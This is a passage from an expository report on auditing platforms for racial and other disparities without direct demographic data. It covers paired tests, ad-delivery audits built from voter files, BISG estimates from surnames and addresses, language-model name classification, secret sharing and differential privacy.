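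Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful because it harms one group more, even if the harm was unintended. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that this puts "a racial thumb on the scales", because employers have to watch the racial results of their policies and make decisions based on them. A platform that audits for fairness could face the same pressure. Once it has measured a gap, the easiest way to close it may be to favour some users because of their race.

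The Partnership on AI answers that ignoring race does not make a decision neutral. For instance, some credit scores use criminal history, which partly reflects which neighbourhoods the police patrol. A supporter of colour-blind policy could reply that lenders should drop an unfair input for everyone, which requires no racial preference. But to identify the unfair input, the lender would need to know the race of at least a sample of applicants.

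The two sides disagree most deeply about whether an unintended disparity between groups is wrong in itself. If it is not, an audit that finds one has not found an injustice, and the reply that disparities will go unproven is weak. Both sides agree that a host should not turn away guests for being Black. Colour-blind policy forbids this too, so someone has to be able to detect it, but that does not always require a record of every user's race. SOS Racisme, for example, sent matched groups of people to nightclubs to see whom the doormen would let in.

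### Giving the affected groups control

Several proposals would keep the measurement but take control of the data away from the company. Andrus and Villeneuve favour data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and govern it together, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages the data. On the rental platform, guests could tell a trust their ethnicity, and the platform would send the trust its booking records and get back only acceptance rates. An ordinary outside auditor could do this too, but in a trust or cooperative the guests or their representatives could also help choose the categories, decide which disparities to investigate and refuse other uses of the data.

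Andrus and Villeneuve argue that encryption can complement this arrangement by hiding people's answers, though encryption alone gives them no say over the audit. They also see weaknesses in their proposal. If a trust pays for data, poorer people may give up more privacy than others, a realistic concern given how strongly payment influenced the job seekers surveyed by He and colleagues. The pooled data can still expose people who never joined the trust. Trusts also need expertise in measuring discrimination, and companies are unlikely to work with them unless outside pressure forces them to. Because joining is voluntary, the results would suffer from the same selection bias as a survey.

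*Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* (McCullough and Villeneuve, 2025), written for the Partnership on AI, describes several degrees of control that people who supply data can have over an audit. At the lowest, the company gives some users a questionnaire and may never tell them the outcome. At the highest, the people who supply the data decide how the audit works, with advice from the company's team. The guidelines also warn of "participation washing", in which a company consults people mainly to appear to have their approval.

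Giving the affected group a right to stop an audit would go further still. McCullough and Villeneuve recommend that people have a clear way to contest the existence of a system they consider fundamentally unjust, and that companies stop using a system whose bias they cannot fix. Both are ways to stop the audited system rather than the audit. Individuals can withdraw their own consent, but under the guidelines, companies should design the audit so that it can continue without them.

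Privacy dependencies are a good reason to want a collective veto, because an audit can affect group members who never agreed to it. But it is hard to decide who would hold the veto. A majority of a group might block an audit that some members need in order to prove discrimination, and a company that expected bad results would welcome that.

Indigenous peoples have the most experience with collective control of data. Andrus and Villeneuve describe tribes that ran their own data collection and rejected "blood quantum", an externally imposed standard that defines membership by fraction of ancestry. In Canada, First Nations developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), which guide their own large health survey. In 2002, the Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research within its territory, a power close to a veto. These communities have governments that can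 decide for their members, whereas Muslim guests on a rental site or gay users of a job board have no such body.

The nearest examples Andrus and Villeneuve could find among platforms were early moves by Meta and Airbnb to have a third party hold the data for fairness tests. This keeps sensitive records away from the company but does not by itself give users a say in what the company tests or what it does about the results.

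## Auditing without demographic data from users

SOS Racisme's nightclub tests have online equivalents, which use invented users or real people whose race is already in public records. Other methods involve searching users' posts for signs of unequal treatment, or trying to improve a system for the people it serves worst without finding out who they are.

### Invented guests with different names

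In a paired test, an auditor sends requests that are identical except for a detail that signals a group, usually a name. *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017) describes a test of this kind on Airbnb in July 2015. The researchers created twenty guest accounts without photographs, ten with distinctively white names and ten with distinctively Black names. They messaged roughly 6,400 hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington to ask whether a listing was free on a weekend about eight weeks away. Each host heard from one randomly chosen account.

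Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with white names and 42% of requests from those with Black names. With roughly 3,200 requests per group, the standard error of the gap is about 1.2 percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was about the same for cheap and expensive listings, and for shared and whole homes. It came mostly from hosts whose reviews showed no recent Black guest. Among the 29% of hosts whose reviews did show one, the gap was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

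Edelman and colleagues randomly assigned the name each host saw, so the names must have caused the difference. The names may have signalled class as well as race, since distinctively Black names are more common among poorer Americans. The test guests also had no reviews, and good reviews might narrow the gap. The researchers doubted that reviews would remove it, partly because hosts rejected ordinary Airbnb guests about as often as the test guests.

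The eight-point gap is about three times the one Airbnb measured among real guests in 2021, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The measurements were six years apart, and real guests often have reviews and can choose which hosts to approach. A paired test measures how hosts respond to one kind of request, which may differ from what guests typically experience.

Platforms can also stop these tests. The researchers had hoped for about 10,000 responses, but Airbnb shut down their accounts. On the hypothetical rental platform, an auditor would need about 1,200 requests under each set of names for an 80% chance of detecting the three-point gap.

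A larger test would still miss any disparity that does not depend on the name. Suppose hosts on the hypothetical platform ignore names. They accept 97% of guests who have several past stays and 85% of guests who do not. If 75% of group A's guests have several past stays but only 50% of group B's do, hosts will accept 94% of group A and 91% of group B, the same three-point gap as before. But they would accept 85% of new test accounts under either set of names, so the auditor would find no gap. Group B's guests might have fewer past stays because hosts used to turn them away.

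Systems that learn from behaviour are especially hard to test with invented users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) explain in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* that Meta's advertising system draws on what a user and similar users have done before. A Black user may see more ads for a college because other Black users showed interest in it. A new account has no browsing history. An auditor could create one by browsing for several weeks, but would have to guess what a typical Black or white user does online, and the result would depend on that guess.

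### Real audiences from voter files

Some US states record race when people register to vote, and make the records public. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, used North Carolina's file to test Facebook's advertising system. Facebook tells advertisers roughly where the people who saw an ad were, but not their race, so the researchers built audiences in which location revealed race. The method works as follows:

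1. The auditor selects Black voters from one set of television market areas, such as Raleigh, and the same number of white voters from another, such as Charlotte.
2. The auditor uploads their details, and the platform finds those who have accounts.
3. The auditor runs two ads to this audience at the same time and with the same budget.
4. The platform reports how many people in each area saw each ad. The auditor counts viewers in Raleigh as Black and viewers in Charlotte as white, and discards views elsewhere, which were about 10% of the total in the 2019 study.
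5. The auditor compares the Black share of the two ads' viewers.
6. The auditor repeats the test with the areas swapped, to rule out differences between the areas themselves.

If *n* is the number of viewers, the skew between ads 1 and 2 is

$$D = \frac{n_{1,\text{Black}}}{n_{1,\text{Black}} + n_{1,\text{white}}} - \frac{n_{2,\text{Black}}}{n_{2,\text{Black}} + n_{2,\text{white}}}.$$

The second ad is necessary because a single ad might reach a mostly Black audience for reasons unrelated to its content. Fewer white people may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have paid more to reach them. These conditions affect both ads equally, so a difference between the ads must come from how the platform handled their content.

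Ali and colleagues found that, with identical targeting, job ads for the lumber industry reached an audience that was 72% white, while ads for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black. To test whether viewers' reactions caused such skews, they made stereotypically male and female images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank square but software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered the ads differently, which suggests that its automated predictions skewed delivery before any viewer had reacted.

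Because a platform could reply that lumber and taxi jobs really do interest different people, Imana and colleagues compared more similar opportunities. They advertised online degrees from for-profit and public colleges, using the same wording and no pictures of people. None of the colleges was very selective, but on average Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers expected the algorithm to reproduce that difference.

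Researchers ran three pairs of ads on Meta, each including an ad for a for-profit college, and tested each pair on two audiences of 30,000 people. The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in five. When the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, the gaps between the paired ads grew, in one case from 7 percentage points to 11. By then, Meta had begun correcting the delivery of housing, job and credit ads under a legal settlement, but the correction did not cover education ads.

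These audits give strong evidence about the ads they test, but extending them is laborious. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, by the same three researchers, points out that auditors have to redesign the controls for each new kind of ad and pay for every test. The method also relies on information that voters reported to an election office for another purpose. Auditors don't have to ask users for their race, but the voters do not know that they are part of an experiment and so cannot consent to it.

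The researchers propose that platforms let approved auditors see the algorithm's scores for how relevant an ad is to each group. The auditor would supply the ad and a list of people, and the platform would return the scores with random noise added to protect privacy. In the job-ad case they analysed, the auditor would typically need about four times as many people because of the noise. The auditor would still have to know which group each person belongs to.

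### When the voter file does not record race

Only a few states record race in their public voter files. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) studied how to audit ad delivery in other states by estimating race with BISG, the standard US method based on surname and place of residence. They tested the approach with simulated ads, using error rates from a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was known. When they labelled people as Black if the estimated probability was above 50%, 47% of those labelled Black were white, and 14% of those labelled white were Black.

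These errors mix the two halves of the audience, which hides part of any skew. Suppose one ad reaches 8.7% of the Black people and 11.3% of the white people in its audience, while another reaches 10% of each group. With correct labels and equal numbers in each group, the Black share of viewers is 43.5% for the first ad and 50% for the second, a gap of 6.5 points. With labels as inaccurate as those in North Carolina, the measured gap shrinks to about 2.2 points.

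If the platform treats both groups alike, labelling errors affect both ads equally and on average create no gap between them. A significant skew is therefore informative, but an audit can also miss a skew that exists. This assumes that the algorithm's behaviour depends on people's true race and is not otherwise related to the labelling errors.

Auditors can reduce errors by labelling only people whose race is easier to predict. Raising the threshold for labelling to 70% cut the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but also excluded more people. Auditors can also use the known error rates to estimate the true totals from the reported ones. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, this correction revealed moderate skews that the uncorrected test had missed.

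No real audit has yet shown that the correction works. It magnifies chance differences as well as real ones, and the significance test does not account for this, so an auditor could find a skew that does not exist. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they corrected only for the average error and left its variability to future work. They also advise auditors to measure the error rates in the place they are studying, which may be impossible in a state that does not record voters' race.

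### Finding groups through the words in posts

An auditor of a content moderation system can begin with posts instead of people, who are the starting point for advertising audits. Twitter used a model to score English tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning content that was unpleasant but did not break the site's rules. It did not recommend high-scoring tweets to people who did not already follow the author. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) investigated which harmless tweets this model penalised.

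Human reviewers had already judged a large sample of tweets, with five people reading each one. The Twitter researchers picked out the tweets that the model had flagged but the reviewers considered harmless. They trained a second, simpler model to recognise these mistakes from the words in a tweet. Then they examined the 350 words, out of about 6,300, that most strongly predicted a mistake.

The words included "gay", "Muslim", "Black" and "deaf", slurs that some groups have reclaimed, and words like "racist" that people use when objecting to abuse. The search also found identity terms, including "Islam" and "woman", that were missing from a standard list for testing such models. Auditors who start from a list of sensitive words can miss such terms because they test only for problems they already suspect.

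To reduce the mistakes, the researchers retrained the model with about 46,000 more tweets containing the affected identity terms and other selected words. For each word, they estimated the probability that the model would score an abusive tweet without the word higher than a harmless tweet with it. The gap in this probability between the best and worst words fell only from 0.317 to 0.264. Results got worse for some words, and they could not explain why.

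This method shows which language a system penalises too often, but not how often it penalises a group of people, because a tweet containing "Muslim" may come from a Muslim or from someone writing about Muslims. The list can also miss small communities whose words are rare, and English-language Twitter was dominated by American and British users. Yee and colleagues also warn that the reviewers may have been biased. If reviewers mistake a dialect for abuse and the model learns to do the same, comparing their decisions will not reveal the error.

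### Protecting the worst-served users

Some researchers have tried to make systems fairer without identifying groups. Developers normally train a model to minimise its average error, which can favour the majority. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for 90% of its users and 25% wrong for the other 10%, so the average error is 7%. If a new version gets 4% wrong for the majority and 30% for the minority, the average falls to 6.6%, so training would favour the new version. Minority users may then leave, and the next version will have even less data about them.

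In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) proposed making the error of the worst-served group as small as possible instead. The aim is

$$\min_\theta \max_k \; \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell(\theta; Z)],$$

where θ stands for the model's settings, *Z* for a user's data, and ℓ for the error, which the formula averages over each group *k*. A developer without group labels cannot calculate this directly, but can assume that every group makes up at least a certain share of users, such as 10%. Training then prepares the model for the worst case in which badly served users become more common, within a limit that depends on that share. In practice, the method ignores errors below a threshold and gives large errors extra weight.

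The researchers tested the method on a system that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on tweets in standard and African-American English, and collected 1,000 responses from online workers who retyped tweets with its help. They then used the responses to simulate what would happen as dissatisfied users left. For African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The results for standard English were slightly worse. The workers were assigned a dialect to type, so their answers are only indirect evidence about people who normally write that way.

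The worst-served users may not belong to the group an auditor is concerned about. Suppose the speech recogniser fails most often for people with poor microphones, who are equally common in every ethnic group. Training would concentrate on microphones, and a smaller gap caused by accents could remain. The method sets an upper limit on the average error of any group above the assumed size, but that limit can be far above a group's actual error, so lowering it may not help that group. For this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues considered their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions.

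A company also cannot use the method to check whether it has narrowed the gap between two groups. The researchers needed tweets with dialect labels to show that the method worked. A later method, Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues published in 2021, retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong. Its developers also used a small set of examples with group labels to tune it. Methods like these may reduce unfairness when labels are scarce, but they don't replace an audit.

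### Synthetic test data

Synthetic data consists of artificial records with statistical patterns similar to those in real data. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, propose using it when a company's records do not include race. A bank might know its applicants' savings, occupations and loan outcomes, while a census records occupation and race. An auditor can join the two through occupation, using the formula

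$$p(\text{outcome, savings, occupation, race}) = p(\text{occupation})\,p(\text{outcome, savings} \mid \text{occupation})\,p(\text{race} \mid \text{occupation}).$$

The auditor uses this to generate artificial applicants, runs the bank's model on them and compares the results by race.

The researchers tried this on three public datasets about income, reoffending and credit. They split each dataset's columns in two to imitate a company's records and a census, then joined the halves through a single shared variable. Fairness measurements on the synthetic data closely matched those on the real data. But the two halves described the same people, whereas a platform's users may differ from the people in a census. For the reoffending data, the shared variable was a risk score, which no census contains.

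The formula also assumes that people of different races in the same occupation have the same savings and loan outcomes on average. If Black nurses have less in savings than white nurses, the synthetic data will not show it. On the hypothetical rental platform, an auditor might use neighbourhood to join booking records to a census. If every neighbourhood had the same mix of groups A and B, the synthetic data would show an acceptance rate of 93.7% for both groups, hiding the three-point gap.

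Synthetic data can hide disparities even when its source includes race. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending in Georgia and the other public health insurance coverage in New York. They used four programs to generate synthetic records from complete real ones. Whenever the real data contained a disparity, the synthetic data understated it. Data from one program, PrivBayes, always made treatment look equal. By contrast, real group totals with random noise added usually gave accurate results.

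The two studies may disagree partly because they used different methods. Ramineni and colleagues mostly copied proportions directly from the data, and when they tried CTGAN, one of the programs in the other study, it reproduced the relationship between race and income much less accurately. Their better results still depend on a shared variable capturing nearly all of the connection between race and the outcome, which an auditor without race labels can't verify.

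Zaccour and colleagues report that the consultancy Deloitte and the organisation Algorithm Audit already present synthetic data as a tool for audits. It could help auditors test their software before real records arrive. But a company should not use it to show that its system is fair, because the errors in the simulated audits consistently made disparities look smaller than they were.

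## Estimating race and ethnicity from names and addresses

Most platforms know their users' surnames and roughly where they live. In the United States, both are correlated with race, so an auditor can use them to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Imana and colleagues used these probabilities to sort voters into audiences for simulated ads, but auditors can also use them to describe millions of users without labeling any individual.

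Estimating race and ethnicity requires only a name and a location, so its main advantage is that it covers people who ignore surveys as well as those who reply. Outsiders can also make these estimates. For example, California does not ask voters for their race, so *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, estimates it from their names and where they live.

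Estimates can also let a platform avoid storing a race next to each name. LinkedIn considered inferring members' race from the affiliations they had expressed. According to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), it dropped the idea because it did not want to assign a race to anyone and because affiliations are unreliable evidence of background. Instead, the company calculates new probabilities of members' race for each test, deletes them afterwards, and lets members opt out. Opting out is weaker than consent because many members probably don't know about the calculation.

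### The BISG formula

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Geocoding here means matching an address to a census area. Write *r* for a racial or ethnic group, *s* for a surname and *g* for an area. The probability that a randomly chosen person has all three is

$$\Pr(r,s,g) = \Pr(s)\,\Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r,s).$$

The last term is the share of people in group *r* with surname *s* who live in area *g*. To know it for everyone, an auditor would need a count of every surname by race in every neighbourhood. BISG avoids this by assuming that surname and place are independent within a racial group. For example, Black people with the surname Washington would be no more likely to live in a given area than other Black people. The last term then becomes Pr(*g*|*r*), the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Pr(*s*) is the same for every group and cancels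 out, which leaves

$$\Pr(r\mid s,g) = \frac{\Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r'\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r')} \;\propto\; \Pr(r\mid s)\times\Pr(g\mid r).$$

Both inputs come from the US census. The Census Bureau's surname list gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname. Its population tables give the number of people from each group in each area, which may be a block, a larger tract or a ZIP code area. To get Pr(*g*|*r*), the auditor divides a group's count in the area by the group's total, as *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains.

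Suppose that people with a certain surname are evenly split between two groups, so Pr(*r*|*s*) is 0.5 for each. An area is home to four in every 10,000 members of group 1 nationwide (0.0004) and one in every 10,000 members of group 2 (0.0001). Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.0002 for group 1 and 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for group 2. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.00025, gives an 80% chance that a resident with that surname belongs to group 1 and a 20% chance that they belong to group 2.

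These percentages differ from the racial mix of the area. If the country has 40 million people in group 1 and 200 million in group 2, the area has 16,000 residents from group 1 and 20,000 from group 2. Most residents belong to group 2, but the surname is five times as common in group 1, because equal numbers of people in each group have it and group 1 is a fifth the size of group 2. If the surname were missing from the census list, researchers would usually substitute the racial make-up of the national population. The estimate would then match the area's mix, 44% group 1 and 56% group 2.

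The independence assumption is not strictly true. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more common in places such as Koreatown in Los Angeles. BISG will slightly understate the chance that a Kim in Koreatown is Asian, and overstate it in a neighbourhood where most Asian residents are Indian. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction proposed by the statisticians Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman that uses surname counts by place from state voter files.

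### Labels and fractions

An auditor can turn these probabilities into results for groups in two ways. One is to assign each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. In the example, everyone in the area with the evenly split surname would count as a member of group 1, although on average one in five is not. This method is convenient when an auditor has to sort people into groups, such as to build an audience for an ad.

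The other way is to let each person count fractionally towards every group, so that a resident with the surname adds 0.8 of a person to group 1 and 0.2 to group 2. Osoba and colleagues use this approach at LinkedIn. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that person *i* belongs to group *j*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 when a host accepts that person's booking request and 0 otherwise, the estimated acceptance rate for group *j* is the weighted average

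$$\hat{\mu}_j = \frac{\sum_i p_{ij}\,y_i}{\sum_i p_{ij}}.$$

Suppose three guests have probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 of belonging to group 1 rather than group 2, and hosts reject only the guest with 0.1. Group 1's estimated acceptance rate is (0.8 + 0.6) / 1.5, or 93%, and group 2's is (0.2 + 0.4) / 1.5, or 40%. If a 50% threshold were used to assign each guest to one group, the rates would be 100% and 0%.

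Averaging people's probabilities of belonging to each group usually gives a better estimate of the group's size than labelling each person with their most likely group. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, compared the two approaches on Florida voters who had stated their race. Labelling overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging understated it by 1.4. Many Black voters have surnames that are also common among white people, so labelling can count a voter with a 30% chance of being Black as white. Averaging includes that 30% in the estimate of the Black share.

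BISG probabilities can give accurate estimates of group sizes but inaccurate estimates of disparities between groups. An average outcome weighted by these probabilities is reliable only if race and outcome are unrelated among people who share a surname and an area. Even so, using the probabilities directly is closer to BISG's intended purpose than assigning each person to one group. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates*, which adds up probabilities to describe injured workers in Washington State, notes that the method is "not designed to assign race/ethnicity to individual records."

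### From health plans to lenders

BISG came from health research. American health plans wanted to know whether members of different races received equally good care, but often had no record of race. Fiscella and Fremont (2006), in *Use of Geocoding and Surname Analysis to Estimate Race and Ethnicity*, found promise in pairing surnames with addresses. Elliott, Fremont and colleagues (2008), in *A New Method for Estimating Race/Ethnicity and Associated Disparities*, used Bayes' rule to combine the two and tested the result on nearly two million members of a national health plan who had reported their race. A year later they added the Census Bureau's latest surname list, in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (2009).

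Fair-lending regulators had a similar problem with car loans and other non-mortgage credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lending, described how it uses BISG in *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014). The paper cited research showing that surname and address together predict race and ethnicity more accurately than either alone.

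Researchers have since applied BISG to policing, eviction and voter turnout, and Meta uses it to measure racial differences in who sees its ads. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses BISG with individual tax records to study which racial groups benefit from the mortgage interest deduction.

### First names, rare surnames and marriage

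A first name can add information that a surname lacks, especially for Black Americans. An extension called BIFSG, which Ioan Voicu published in 2018, multiplies in one more term, the share of each group that has the first name *f*:

$$\Pr(r\mid f,s,g) \propto \Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r)\,\Pr(f\mid r).$$

If the resident in the earlier example has a first name that is three times as common in group 2 as in group 1, the probability of belonging to group 1 falls from 80% to 57%. Using first names also requires assuming that they are independent of surnames and places within each group. This assumption is doubtful for Asian Americans, since a person with a Korean surname is more likely than a person with an Indian one to have a Korean first name.

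For years the extension also lacked good data. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) provides a table of 4,250 first names compiled from mortgage applications. In April 2026 the Census Bureau released its own first-name table for the first time, with 53,616 names, along with an updated list of 156,620 surnames. Each covers about 90% of the population, because the Bureau leaves out names held by fewer than 100 people.

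The surname list omits about a tenth of people, and some groups more than others. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, found that it left out 16 to 18% of Asian voters in Florida and North Carolina, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters. Standard BISG can estimate the race of people missing from the list only from where they live.

Dasanaike and Imai predict race for surnames missing from the census list by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces so that similar names get similar numbers. They trained one model on the embeddings of surnames that are on the list. Another, trained on the full names of two million voters in four Southern states other than North Carolina, was even more accurate. For North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in the estimated Hispanic share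 of a neighbourhood from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0. The researchers expect smaller gains outside the South.

Marriage causes a different kind of error, because a woman who takes her husband's surname may get a high probability of belonging to his racial group instead of her own. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) suggests restoring her earlier surname where records show it, since a considerable share of married women in several Southern states keep it as a middle name. Otherwise, an auditor can drop the married surname or give it less weight. A platform that has only a member's current surname may not know which women need the correction.

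### Asking a language model

An auditor can now also give a name to a large language model and ask for the person's race. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested this on 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Given each voter's full name and county, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83.8% correctly, compared with 78.0% for BISG with first and middle names added. Among Black voters, Gemini classified 82% correctly, compared with 67% for BISG. Without the county, Gemini's overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point, so it could be useful to a platform that has no addresses.

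The advantage depends heavily on the model. Dasanaike compared 35 models in four states, and at the lowest reasoning settings only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the name-supplemented version of BISG in every state. Newer models were not reliably better, and extra reasoning sometimes made results worse. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample as white and classified only a third of the voters correctly.

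A language model used this way also returns a single label, so an auditor loses the benefit of having a probability for each group. Dasanaike addressed this by training a small classifier on the model's labels, which produced well-calibrated probabilities in Florida and North Carolina. Calibrated means that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it. A platform that uses a commercial model may also have to send its users' names to another company, which raises privacy concerns. Models that run on the platform's own computers avoid this, and the best of them came close to BISG with first and middle names.

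Chasalow and colleagues use a language model more sparingly, asking it only for lists of surnames typical of each group. They then cluster similar names and compare where each cluster is common with where each group lives to estimate how likely people in each group are to have names from that cluster. This step is necessary because the lists can mislead. Their list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The method nearly matched standard BISG at identifying white voters but was worse for Asian voters, for whom the list was poor.

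### Where estimation stops

BISG can estimate only the categories in the census tables. It combines Chinese, Indian and Korean Americans into one group with Pacific Islanders, and its estimates for Native American and multiracial people are so weak that the study of injured workers left them out. Few other countries publish surnames by ethnicity. Language models and name lists work without such a table, but they cannot distinguish groups that have the same names. In Costa Rica, many Indigenous people have Spanish names. Gemini put the Indigenous share of voters there at 0.2%, compared with 2.4% in the census, according to Dasanaike's earlier *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026).

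Religion can be guessed from names in some countries. In India, Gemini's estimates of each religious group's share differed from the census by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Lebanon's voter register records each person's religious sect. Most families there marry within their sect, so many surnames are distinctive. In a sample with equal numbers from the seven largest sects, Gemini correctly identified the sect of 66.5% of voters. It correctly identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34% of Greek Catholics, who share names with other Christians.

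Even a distinctive name may reveal ancestry rather than faith. When Chasalow and colleagues applied their method to Lebanon, it gave some voters a 98% chance of being Armenian Orthodox, but only about 75% of them were. Most of the others were Armenian Catholics or Protestants. The test also took the number of people from each sect in each town from the voter register itself, because Lebanon has not held a census since 1932.

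Where names reveal religion, anyone with a list of names can infer it, including people who want to persecute a minority. A platform that estimates religion from names adds to this danger if it keeps the estimates. Fractional counting protects people only if the platform deletes the individual probabilities, because a file giving someone a 97% chance of belonging to a minority sect is nearly as dangerous as one that labels them a member.

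Sexual orientation is harder to estimate and more dangerous to record. Names and addresses reveal little about it, so a platform would have to use more intimate evidence, such as the apps people use or what they read. Xandr's records of who used Grindr were one example. Even if the law allows such an inference, it would create the record people fear, including for those who have never told anyone they are gay. Bogen advises practitioners to take great care before inferring characteristics that "resist observation", and to prefer methods that do not produce sensitive information about identifiable people.

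## Measuring disparities without anyone seeing individual records

A list of survey answers or race estimates is dangerous because it links named people to groups. The result of a fairness audit doesn't need that link, since it usually consists of a few totals for each group, such as how many booking requests hosts accepted and refused. Totals alone can serve as legal evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a Dutch tax agency's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the institute used only tables of the system's right and wrong decisions for each group, and its analysis later supported a finding of indirect discrimination.

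Some engineers see the conflict between privacy and fairness as largely a technical problem. If software can calculate totals without showing anyone the individual records, a platform can measure disparities without giving any employee or hacker a list to misuse. Osoba and colleagues call LinkedIn's system an "existence proof" that this is feasible at industrial scale. The system uses secure computation, which hides the records during the calculation, and differential privacy, which limits what anyone can work out from the results.

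### Splitting an answer into two shares

Secret sharing is one of the simplest forms of secure computation. He et al. describe a version for job applicants. Let *x* be 1 if a person belongs to group B and 0 if not. Software picks a random number *r* and sends two shares, *x* + *r* and *x* − *r*, to different organisations. If *x* is 1 and *r* is 7, the shares are 8 and −6. An organisation that holds only the 8 can't tell whether it came from 1 + 7 or 0 + 8. Adding the shares and halving the result gives (8 − 6) / 2 = 1, the original value of *x*.

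Two organisations can calculate a group's average without combining any one person's shares. Suppose the hypothetical rental platform holds one share for each of three guests, and an independent trustee holds each guest's other share.

| Guest | *x* | *r* | Platform's share | Trustee's share | Host's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | −6 | Accepted |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | Accepted |
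| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −3 | Refused |

Neither organisation keeps the columns for *x* and *r*. The platform's shares add up to 16 and the trustee's to −12. Together they make 4, and half of that is 2, the number of guests in group B. For the two accepted guests, the sums are 11 and −9, which gives one accepted guest from group B. The group's acceptance rate is therefore 50%. If *c*ᵢ₁ and *c*ᵢ₂ are guest *i*'s shares and *y*ᵢ is 1 when the host accepts, the general formula is

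$$\mu_B = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,(c_{i1} + c_{i2})}{\sum_i (c_{i1} + c_{i2})}.$$

In this simple version, the trustee has to know which guests were successful. More complete protocols also hide the hosts' decisions, but they need more computation and more messages between the parties. The random numbers also have to come from a very large range. If *r* were always between 0 and 9, a share of 10 would reveal that *x* was 1. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so every share is equally likely whatever the answer.

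People still have to trust whoever handles their data. In the version for job applicants, an independent organisation receives each answer and splits it into shares, so it sees the answer at least briefly. Splitting the answer on the applicant's device would avoid this. In either case, the two holders could secretly pool their shares and recover everyone's answers.

The idea seems to appeal to people once they understand it. Job seekers surveyed by He and colleagues gave an average rating of 76.2 out of 100 to a scheme that anonymised and encrypted data, and 86.5 to one that also divided the data between organisations. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses secure computation to measure wage gaps by gender and race without any participant revealing private information.

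### Changing some answers at random

Secure computation produces exact totals, which can reveal information about individuals. Suppose an auditor counts the members of group B among 500 guests, then repeats the count with one guest left out. The difference between the two results shows whether that guest belongs to group B, even though nobody saw any individual records.

Differential privacy guards against this by adding randomness. In the local form, which LinkedIn uses, software alters each person's answer before combining it with anyone else's. A method *M* satisfies the definition if, for any two true answers *x* and *x*′ and any set of outputs *S*,

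$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S].$$

This means no output can be more than *e*^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. When ε is close to zero, the output is almost equally likely whatever the true answer is, so it reveals very little.

Randomised response is a method of this kind that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. If there are *k* possible answers, software keeps the true one with probability *p* and switches to each of the others with probability *q*, where

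$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1}.$$

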